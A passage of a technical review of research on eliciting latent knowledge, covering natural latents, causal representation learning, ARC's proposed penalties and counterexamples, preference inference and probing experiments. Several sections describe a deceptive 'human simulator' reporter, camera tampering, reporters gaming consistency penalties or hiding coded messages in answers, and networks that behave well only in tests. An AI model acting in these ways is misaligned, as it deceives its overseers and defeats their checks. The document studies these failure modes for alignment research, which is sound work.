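Quine left the question open. Johannesson (2022) proved in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* that the answer is yes for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a computer could list. So equal predictions alone can't guarantee a translation.

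In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the same indeterminacy but point out that concepts often converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Trained networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee this convergence.

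### Two agents and two observables

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be what happens in two different places or at two different times. Alice's model also has a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob's has $\Lambda^B$. The theorems assume two things about these models:

- *Agreement on observables.* Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about anything else.
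- *Mediation.* Each agent's latent variable explains everything that the two observables have in common, so that $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.

Alice wants to be certain that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whichever latent variable Bob happens to use. For this she needs a third condition, *redundancy*, which means that each observable is enough to work out the latent variable:

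$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, since any one patch shows the colour. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about a distant chunk.

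### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

The first theorem applies to any two latent variables $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ over the same observables $X_1$ and $X_2$. If $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

To see why, suppose some value of $\Lambda$ left two values of $\Lambda'$ possible, red and blue. Given that value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ would sometimes indicate red and $X_2$ would sometimes indicate blue. The two observables are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so both would sometimes happen at once. But redundancy means they always indicate the same colour, so $\Lambda$ can't have left both values possible.

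Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately. The conditional entropy $H(A\mid B)$ measures how much uncertainty about $A$ remains on average after learning $B$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If $\epsilon_{med}$ is the information that the observables still share once $\Lambda$ is known, then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{med}+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$$

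Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The first batch's majority is only approximately redundant, because the second batch occasionally has a different majority. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

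A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is that close to one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. If Carol uses 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. If she counts the errors separately, the bound falls to 0.058, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

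The majority does not determine the bias. Two batches from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have more in common than a majority of heads, so the majority is redundant but doesn't mediate.

### Why nothing weaker is enough

The second theorem shows that, given agreement on observables and mediation, Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

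The "if" half follows from the first theorem, since Alice's latent variable is redundant and Bob's mediates. The "only if" half holds because Bob can use the raw observable $X_1$ as his latent variable. It mediates trivially, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's guarantee covers this choice, so her latent variable must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so Alice's latent variable must also be a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant.

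The guarantee is only that Bob's latent variable determines Alice's, since Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. If both are natural latents, however, each determines the other.

The sick-child model without a fever variable, which predicts the second thermometer reading directly from the first, is an example of Bob's awkward choice. Fever mediates between the two readings, but a single reading doesn't settle whether the child has a fever. By our own calculation, the uncertainty about the fever is 0.47 bits at first and still averages 0.17 bits after one reading, so the theorem gives Alice only a weak guarantee.

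If each observable is a batch of five readings, the average uncertainty about the fever after one batch falls to 0.004 bits. Any model that fully explains how the two batches are related must then determine the fever to within about 0.008 bits, even if it has no variable with that name. For example, a model that predicts the second batch from the first must represent how many of the first five readings were high, which nearly always reveals whether there is a fever.

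This result would not hold if hot tea made a healthy child's readings look exactly like a feverish child's in both batches. The natural latent would then be "something is making this thermometer read high", which covers both fever and tea, and further readings could not separate the two. The choice of observables therefore affects which concepts are guaranteed to translate.

### Which observables make a diamond natural?

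Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorems to the SmartVault, so the analysis here is original. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two frames from the vault's camera, both taken after any theft. As before, the owner assigns probability 0.9 to the diamond being safe, 0.099 to it being stolen while the camera shows an accurate picture, and 0.001 to it being stolen while the camera shows a faked one.

In this simple model, "the diamond appears on camera" is an exact natural latent, and "the diamond is in the room" is very nearly one. A single frame reduces the owner's uncertainty about whether the diamond is in the room from 0.47 bits to 0.011, and the mediation error is 0.008 bits. By the first theorem, any latent variable that mediates exactly between the frames leaves at most about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is in the room.

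This guarantee doesn't ensure a correct translation, because "the diamond appears on camera" is an exact mediator that satisfies the bound but gives the wrong answer whenever someone fakes the picture. The bound limits average uncertainty under the owner's beliefs, and the owner thinks fakes are very rare, so both the direct translator and the human simulator satisfy it. Using the predictor's beliefs about the theft plan doesn't help either. Under those beliefs, every frame shows the diamond, so the frames give no information about the room and their only redundant variable is a constant.

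To make the diamond's presence natural when the camera is faked, the owner needs observables that the diamond affects independently of the camera, such as a scale under the pedestal and a visitor who picks up the stone. Each must show on its own whether the diamond is there. If the thief also leaves a rock of the right weight, the scale can no longer show this, and the owner would have to know about the rock to exclude the scale from the observables.

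Mathematically, anything can be an "observable" if Alice and Bob assign it the same probabilities, even if nobody records it. $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be the light on two sides of the room. The diamond scatters that light whatever the camera shows, so this choice would avoid the fake. But the predictor's training gives it a distribution over footage, and somebody would already have to translate part of its model to find out what it expects the light in the room to do. Natural latents might extend a translation from light to diamonds, but the translation of "light" has to come from somewhere else.

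Even where the function exists, neither theorem shows how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents. The function may also be difficult to compute. If Bob's latent variable is raw video, translating it into "diamond" requires solving the whole problem of recognizing a diamond in video. Another problem is choosing the correct function among the many that fit the same labels.

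### A predictor that predicts better than people

Agreement on observables is a strange assumption for ELK, which matters most when the predictor knows things that people don't. Before seeing the footage from the theft plan, the owner gives a 90.1% chance that it will show the diamond, while the predictor is nearly certain that it will. So the assumption fails in the case the owner most needs to ask about.

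It may hold in ordinary scenes, where people can forecast what happens about as well as the predictor can. The theorems could then show that a translation exists for those scenes. Designers might use the same translation in scenes where the predictor forecasts better than people can, but neither theorem shows that it would remain correct there.

Approximate agreement isn't enough either. An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, considers a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, so 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert either agent to the other's view.

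Their natural latents nevertheless differ by a million bits. For the first agent, the whole message is a natural latent, with errors of around a billionth of a bit. For the second, an empty variable is equally good, because the input and output have nothing in common.

The post also suggests repairs, such as constructing the latent variable by randomly redrawing each observable given the others. In the channel example, the two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent variable implies about the message. A later addition proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables increases.

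One commenter asked whether the original behaviour is a flaw. A short scientific paper can persuade researchers to replace their whole theory of a system, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes change which concepts people use. This seems right as a description of learning, but it also weakens the hope that a small gap in predictive ability between people and machines implies a small gap between their concepts.

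### How often are concepts natural?

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed from each observable alone and the observables are independent once that quantity is known. Two posts from 2026 argue that this almost never happens. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects these conditions to two older measures from information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the most information a variable can contain if each observable determines it. Aaron Wyner measured the least information a variable must contain to explain everything the observables share. An exact natural latent requires these amounts to be equal, and for most distributions they aren't.

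*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room, where the intended natural latent is the room's contents. One percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, so in practice the guarantee depends on the size of the errors, and reducing one error can increase the other. If Carol rounds her coin's bias to the nearest tenth, the rounded value can usually be recovered from either batch, but the two batches will still share some information that the rounded value leaves out. Finer rounding captures more of this shared information, but makes the rounded value harder to recover from one batch.

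The theory also has a gap. An older definition allowed a natural latent to include some randomness of its own, but it gave a less satisfactory guarantee of translation. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent approximately satisfies the older definition, another exists that satisfies the stricter one. In the online version of *Natural Latents*, they report that this proof had a "fatal flaw" and that the question is still open. The two theorems about Alice and Bob don't depend on the proof, but they cover fewer cases than Wentworth and Lorell had hoped.

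*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises both the narrow choice of examples and the hand-waving that connects the mathematics to them. It proposes testing each new result on a fixed list of concepts, much as programmers run the same tests after every change to their code. The list runs from balls, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges and an enclosed gas, through dogs in general and a dog called Fido, to monogamy and consciousness. A commenter suggested adding chairs, which vary widely in shape and may have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

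The harder items on the list matter more for the pointers problem than for ELK, since the owner of a vault only needs to ask about diamonds and cameras. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the theory as relevant to the pointers problem too. But happiness, for example, isn't redundant over photographs in which a forced smile looks the same as a happy one, so someone would have to find other observables that each reveal happiness.

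Sam Eisenstat's related theory, which Abram Demski introduced to a wider audience in *Condensation*, handles many concepts at once. Each latent variable contributes to a particular set of observables. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* illustrates this with 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. One variable gives the centre of a group and affects every point in it, while another gives the centre of a single cluster and affects fewer points.

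The theory scores a model by comparing the information in each set of observables with the information in all the latent variables that contribute to that set. A model scores perfectly if the two amounts are equal for every set. If two models both score perfectly, then each latent variable in one, taken together with the broader ones above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case with a single shared variable.

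Condensation could in principle keep "the camera is faked" separate from "the diamond is in the room", because the first affects only the footage and the second also affects the scale. But a perfect score requires every observable to reveal all the latent variables that contribute to it, and a frame that might be fake doesn't reveal where the diamond is. *Condensation and relevance* notes that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes that the agents' models already correspond on a few given variables.

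### Recovering latent variables by intervening

Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover hidden causes from data such as images. They rule out rival models differently, by using data from several environments in which something has changed the hidden causes. A latent variable is *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions determine it.

As *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains, exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions, because both the true variables and the process that turns them into observations are hidden. In the simplest case, researchers aim to recover each true variable $Z^*$ up to its name and its scale:

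$$Z_j=\psi_j\left(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ reorders the variables, and each $\psi_j$ is a reversible change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 result for linear models, in which the observations are a linear mixture of the latent variables and no two latent states produce the same observation. A *perfect intervention* cuts one latent variable off from its usual causes. One perfect intervention per latent variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to identify the latent variables and the mixture. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that far fewer environments can be enough if each intervention changes several unknown variables at once. The number needed then grows as the logarithm of the number of latent variables.

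Identifiability would be more useful for the vault than Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, because it shows that the data determine the variables, not just that some function between two models exists. If a designer recovered 20 variables this way and one of them represented the diamond, a few labelled examples might be enough to find it. But the 2023 result assumes that different latent states always look different, and a perfect fake looks the same as the real diamond. The designer would also need interventions on every relevant variable, including those nobody knows about.

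*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises an objection much like Quine's. Two different sets of variables can both describe the available interventions as changes to one variable at a time, in which case calling either set the true one is arbitrary. Whether an action changes only one variable depends on the ontology. In the vault example, moving the diamond changes one variable for the owner, the diamond's location, but for a predictor with a separate variable for every point in space, it changes the value at every point the diamond leaves or enters.

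## Telling the right translation from wrong ones that fit the data

Even when a correct translation exists, many wrong ones also fit every label, so both problems need a further rule for choosing among them. The oldest candidate rule is in de Blanc's 2011 paper.

### Matching how two models behave

De Blanc wanted the map between an old ontology and a new one to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming their states would make no difference. The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. An action $x$ moves such a model from state to state with probabilities given by a matrix, $T_0^x$ for the old model and $T_1^x$ for the new one. Each state produces observations with probabilities given by a second matrix, $A_0$ or $A_1$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and a map $\phi^{-1}$ back, which need not be a true inverse, such that

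$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi\approx T_1^x\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_0\,\phi\approx A_1$$

Under the first condition, translating a state into the old model, acting there and translating the result back should give what the new model predicts. Under the second, the two models should predict the same observations. Both conditions must also hold with the models swapped. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits needed to encode outcomes using the wrong probabilities, and chooses the maps with the smallest total divergence.

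The test case was an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns there are five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a good pair of maps. The maps match the two ends correctly and translate the new middle position into each of the old middle positions with probability about one half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

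Christiano and colleagues think it also fails on essentially the same counterexample as their own proposals. If someone tampers with the sensors so that the world looks normal, the best match translates the tampered state into the normal one, because the person's model then predicts the observations correctly.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. The person's model has two states, "safe" and "faked", and the person expects a faked picture to glitch in 5% of frames. The predictor's model has three states: a safe diamond, a clumsy fake that glitches in 5% of frames, and a perfect fake that never glitches. The state does not change over time. Translating three states into two means merging a pair of them, which adds 2 bits to the total whichever pair is merged. The total stays at 2 bits if the perfect fake is translated as "safe", but rises to 2.09 bits if it is translated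 as "faked". De Blanc's rule therefore picks the wrong translation, because a fake that never glitches fits the person's model of a safe diamond.

### Penalizing the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues look for a *regularizer*, a penalty $R$ that training adds to the reporter's loss on the labelled questions:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{loss on labels}+\lambda R$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator tie on the first term, so training should select whichever has the smaller penalty.

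Penalizing complexity, the obvious way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator, could fail when the predictor's model is large and strange. A simulator has to contain a person's whole world model, including how its concepts relate to one another, while a translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. However, those definitions become more complex as the predictor's model becomes larger and stranger, whereas the simulator's complexity depends only on the person's model. If the predictor describes a room in terms of physical fields, a translator that counts the people in it has to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and bodies. In the Game of Life example, the translator must store the full pattern of cells for each object, which grows faster than people's rules for how the object behaves. The simulator might not even need to store a model of people,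 since the predictor probably contains one it can reuse.

A penalty on computation time could favor the translator, because the simulator must work out what a person would infer from the video, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But looking up an answer could be slow in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, and human inference could be fast if the training scenarios are easy. Adding difficult scenarios doesn't necessarily help, since some problems, such as decoding an encrypted message, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample may be easier to overcome than the earlier ones, because someone might design scenarios in which translating is much faster than simulating.

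*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing reporters that rely on what the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that relies on the video is suspicious. The penalty is the amount of computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe.

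The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, it is already settled that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or a person will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing an error, training can favour it, and the reporter will then say that the diamond is safe even when the robber takes it.

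Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on what one particular predictor's variables mean. For example, it might find the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish if those variables meant something else. A simulator needs to find only the video, so it works with any predictor that stores the video in the same place. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and outputting nonsense whenever a spot check pairs it with a different one. This takes few parameters if the predictor is enormous but simple to describe, like a simulation in which every atom obeys the same laws.

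The previous penalties each concern one scenario at a time, while the last is based on suspicious patterns across many. Suppose a robber will succeed unless the vault intervenes, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of faking the picture. Some plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt the memory the camera uses. The predictor accounts for this and gives such plans a 49% chance of producing a fake. A person can notice the memory access but doesn't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%.

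About half of these plans produce a video that shows the diamond. A person who sees one considers a successful defence and a fake equally likely, and hardly ever expects both, because either is enough to explain the picture. Over all plans of this kind, the two reporters give these answers:

| Reporter | Picture faked | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
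| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The simulator's answers imply that a fake makes a successful defence much less likely. This correlation is a side effect of how people explain videos, and training can penalize correlations like it. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by finding the patterns that people will check and changing its answers to remove them. This requires information about where the person's expectations are wrong, and running the whole predictor to get it might take longer than translating. However, a model only twice the size of the person's might reveal most of these errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

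Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They compare the checks to a result in complexity theory, where a verifier can confirm far more claims by questioning two provers instead of one, provided the two can't communicate. A reporter with no information about which other scenarios people will compare is in a similar position, and honesty might be the easiest way for it to stay consistent. At the time of the report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%. If they had a powerful AI and little time, they would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

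### Rewarding answers that vary

ARC's contest produced more rules of this kind. One family of entries rewards reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict, because a human simulator gives the same answer in any two worlds with identical footage.

The Alignment Research Center found a way for a bad reporter to earn the reward. The reporter works out what a person would believe after watching the video, then uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one world that fits those beliefs. With the earlier numbers, it would report a theft in about one in a thousand videos that show the diamond. Its answers would differ between worlds with identical footage, but they would vary at random, regardless of whether the diamond was really there.

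Other entries require the answers to be *useful*. They train a second AI on the reporter's answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter if the second AI does well. A reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Designers can restrict the wording and avoid irrelevant questions. But when tampering is suspected, people can't check many of the relevant facts either, and the reporter could use its answers about those as a code. ARC considered this an additional pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only because of it.

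An entry by Sam Marks required reporters to be continuous. Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in one second, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. The world has barely changed between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden changes would therefore count against the simulator if small changes in the world were also small changes in the predictor's state, but the sizes of these changes need not correspond. For example, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, and inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence while reversing its meaning.

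### The same ambiguity in a person's values

A search for simple explanations can go wrong in value learning as well, and here there is a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. This complete description of the person's behavior is a policy $\pi$. The AI wants to divide it into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, with all their biases. A pair is compatible with the behavior if

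$$p(R)=\pi$$

Any reward function at all belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

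- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces $\pi$.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what they do, and the planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$, since running its planner on its reward function gives $\pi$. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to $\pi$, so it is close to the simplest possible.

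Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. Define the reversed planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

Two descriptions fit a parent who gives medicine to a feverish child. Either the parent wants the child to be well and chooses sensibly, or the parent wants the child to be ill and always chooses the action that serves this goal worst. The descriptions predict the same actions and differ by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the method of choosing. The proof shows that their complexities are close, but not which is lower. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of ten bits could favour the wrong description by about 1,000 to 1.

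These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, since some contrived language could make any chosen pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail a real account of bias needs. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a planner would have to get both effects right. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that it can't learn from behavior. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

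The complexity penalty for reporters fails in a similar way. In both cases, the data come from a person's behavior, and the wrong explanation reproduces the process that generated them. An absurd pair stores the person's policy, and a human simulator stores the person's way of labelling videos, so neither has to represent what the designers were trying to learn.

But the theorem is much harder to get around than ARC's counterexamples. The sensible parent and the perverse one would act identically in every possible situation, so further observation could never tell them apart. By contrast, ARC's two reporters disagree as soon as someone steals the diamond undetected, and a single correct label for such a case would rule out the simulator. The diamond also has a definite location, whereas what counts as a bias may be partly up to us. The theorem assumes that the person and the AI share one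 model of the environment, so an AI with its own ontology would have the translation problem as well.

The theorem also concerns only behavior, so it doesn't rule out learning about a person's values from evidence about how their brain works, although someone would still have to decide which parts of the brain count as wants. Designers can inspect every number in a reporter and every step of its computation. ARC's counterexamples show that particular ways of using this information fail, but nobody has proved that every penalty must fail.

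### Labels that come true under the wrong interpretation

Even if training could guarantee a reporter that translates the predictor's state and never simulates a person, logic gives a reason to think that this would not be enough. In logical terms, the labels are sentences and the translation is an *interpretation*, which assigns something in the predictor to each word. Training looks for an interpretation that makes the sentences true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has at least one such interpretation, whatever the sentences were meant to describe.

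For example, if a lamp in the vault is lit in exactly those training scenarios where the diamond is present, a translator could interpret "diamond" as the predictor's variable for the lamp, and every training label would be true. More varied scenarios would expose this mistake, but they wouldn't expose a reporter that chooses a new interpretation for each sentence. Such a reporter could learn to find something in the predictor's state that makes the sentence true whenever a person would accept it. It would be as useless as a human simulator, even though every answer would have an interpretation in terms of what the predictor computed.

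The designers want the *intended* interpretation, but logic doesn't specify which one that is. One suggestion is to have interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, explain small pieces of the predictor and then larger ones, and to train the reporter to continue their work. The researchers could also track each internal variable from when it first appears in training, since the history of a word often helps to fix its meaning. "Neptune" refers to a certain planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and people have passed the name on ever since. A variable that first appeared when diamonds entered the training data is likewise a better candidate for "diamond" than one that appeared with the lamps.

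This gives the reporter a reason to respect the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also copy any systematic mistakes the researchers make. Christiano and colleagues raise the more basic problem of how researchers decide that an interpretation is correct. If researchers find a neuron that is active whenever a diamond is present, they have to rule out that it represents "a person would think there is a diamond". They might do this by examining how the neuron is connected to others. If they could write down all their checks, training could apply them as a regularizer, so interpretability needs the same missing rule for telling the right translation from wrong ones. Interpretability may still be a better way to look for that rule, because researchers can study real networks instead of imagining the worst case.

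### Does the prediction hold for its usual reason?

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers have this pattern because the predictor's own variables do. A human simulator's answers have it because the simulator searches for a story that people will find consistent. If training could identify these reasons, it could reject the simulator even when the simulator's answers looked perfect, but Christiano and colleagues admitted that they didn't know what a "reason" was.

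ARC has worked on that question ever since. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a quantity by treating things as unrelated until an argument shows how they are connected. Such arguments are weaker than proofs, but ARC hopes they capture why something is true. That year, Christiano proposed using them for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which checks whether the explanation for a prediction in ordinary scenarios also explains it in a new one. Gradient descent might find these explanations while training the network, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes.

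In the vault, the usual explanation for a predicted picture of the diamond is that the diamond stayed on its pedestal and reflected light into a working camera. If a plan feeds a stored picture to the camera, the prediction is the same, but this explanation no longer accounts for it. The owner can reject the plan without a translation for "diamond" or "camera", because raising an alarm requires knowing only that something unusual produced the picture. The owner doesn't have to choose between the direct translator and the human simulator, but learns less.

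The method also has to avoid false alarms. If a robber grabs the diamond and the vault recovers it with a machine that never appeared in training, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason. One way to distinguish this from tampering would be to remove parts of a plan and see how the predictions change. Half of an honest plan may leave the diamond unprotected, but all the cameras will show that it is gone, whereas half of a tampering plan may fool one camera and miss another, so that their images conflict. However, the images would also conflict under half of an honest plan to protect the cameras from a robber's tampering, because some cameras would be left exposed.

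By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had put this application aside to work on explanations themselves. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher doesn't know how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic.

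ARC is currently working on ways to estimate how a neural network behaves without testing it on samples. Suppose you want to know whether numbers below $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, counting each even case as $+1$ and each odd case as $-1$. You check 100 numbers and find 60 even cases and 40 odd ones. Sampling assumes the rest resemble those you checked, so it puts the average over all the numbers at $20/100=0.2$. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that even and odd cases balance, and that the result for one number is no evidence about another. The unchecked numbers are therefore still expected to sum to zero, and the estimated average is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. ARC wants mechanistic estimates for neural networks because a network that behaves well in tests may have learned to do so only in tests.

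The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that type. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. It has a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest to improve it. Trained networks are harder because the method has to account for the structure that training gives them. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. It also expects that the structure of a finished network could be hidden from anyone who examines only the weights, so it plans to record structure as training creates it. This resembles the suggestion to follow each of the predictor's variables from its first appearance.

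In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for a trained network is about as easy as training it. He still expects that explanations would let designers reward a network according to what caused a result, such as a real diamond in front of the camera. ARC has done little work on this use of explanations recently, because Christiano thinks the main obstacle will be finding them.

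## What experiments on trained models show

While ARC works on explanations, other researchers have tried to extract knowledge from the internals of real networks. Few of their experiments can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because the two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If people would get 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no test questions right, a perfect simulator would score 95%, which looks excellent, even though it would get the other 50 wrong. To distinguish the two, an experiment needs test cases where the truth differs from what a person would probably say. The experimenter must know the truth in those cases and keep it out of training.

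### The first attempts

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), appends "Yes" and then "No" to a question. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text), turns the two versions into probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$. Training minimizes

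$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second term is zero when either probability is 0. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

The CCS loss rewards consistency and confidence, not truth. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added a character's opinion to each prompt, and CCS could then detect whether the character agreed instead of whether the answer was right. A prediction of what a person would answer can be just as consistent and confident as a correct answer, so a human simulator can have zero loss here too.

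Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This result passes the test because the truth differs from Bob's answer, but the errors followed simple rules that the researchers had written.

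Roger and colleagues' (2023) work on measurement tampering is the closest early match to the SmartVault. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an event happened. The task is to distinguish cases where the event really happened from cases where something tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

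### Coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with a search over labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for true-or-false labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

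where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. Without $I(D)$, giving every example the same label can score well. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, sometimes accepting a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the result.

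Wen and colleagues used Llama 3 models and compared ICM with training on each dataset's own labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Dataset's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
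| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

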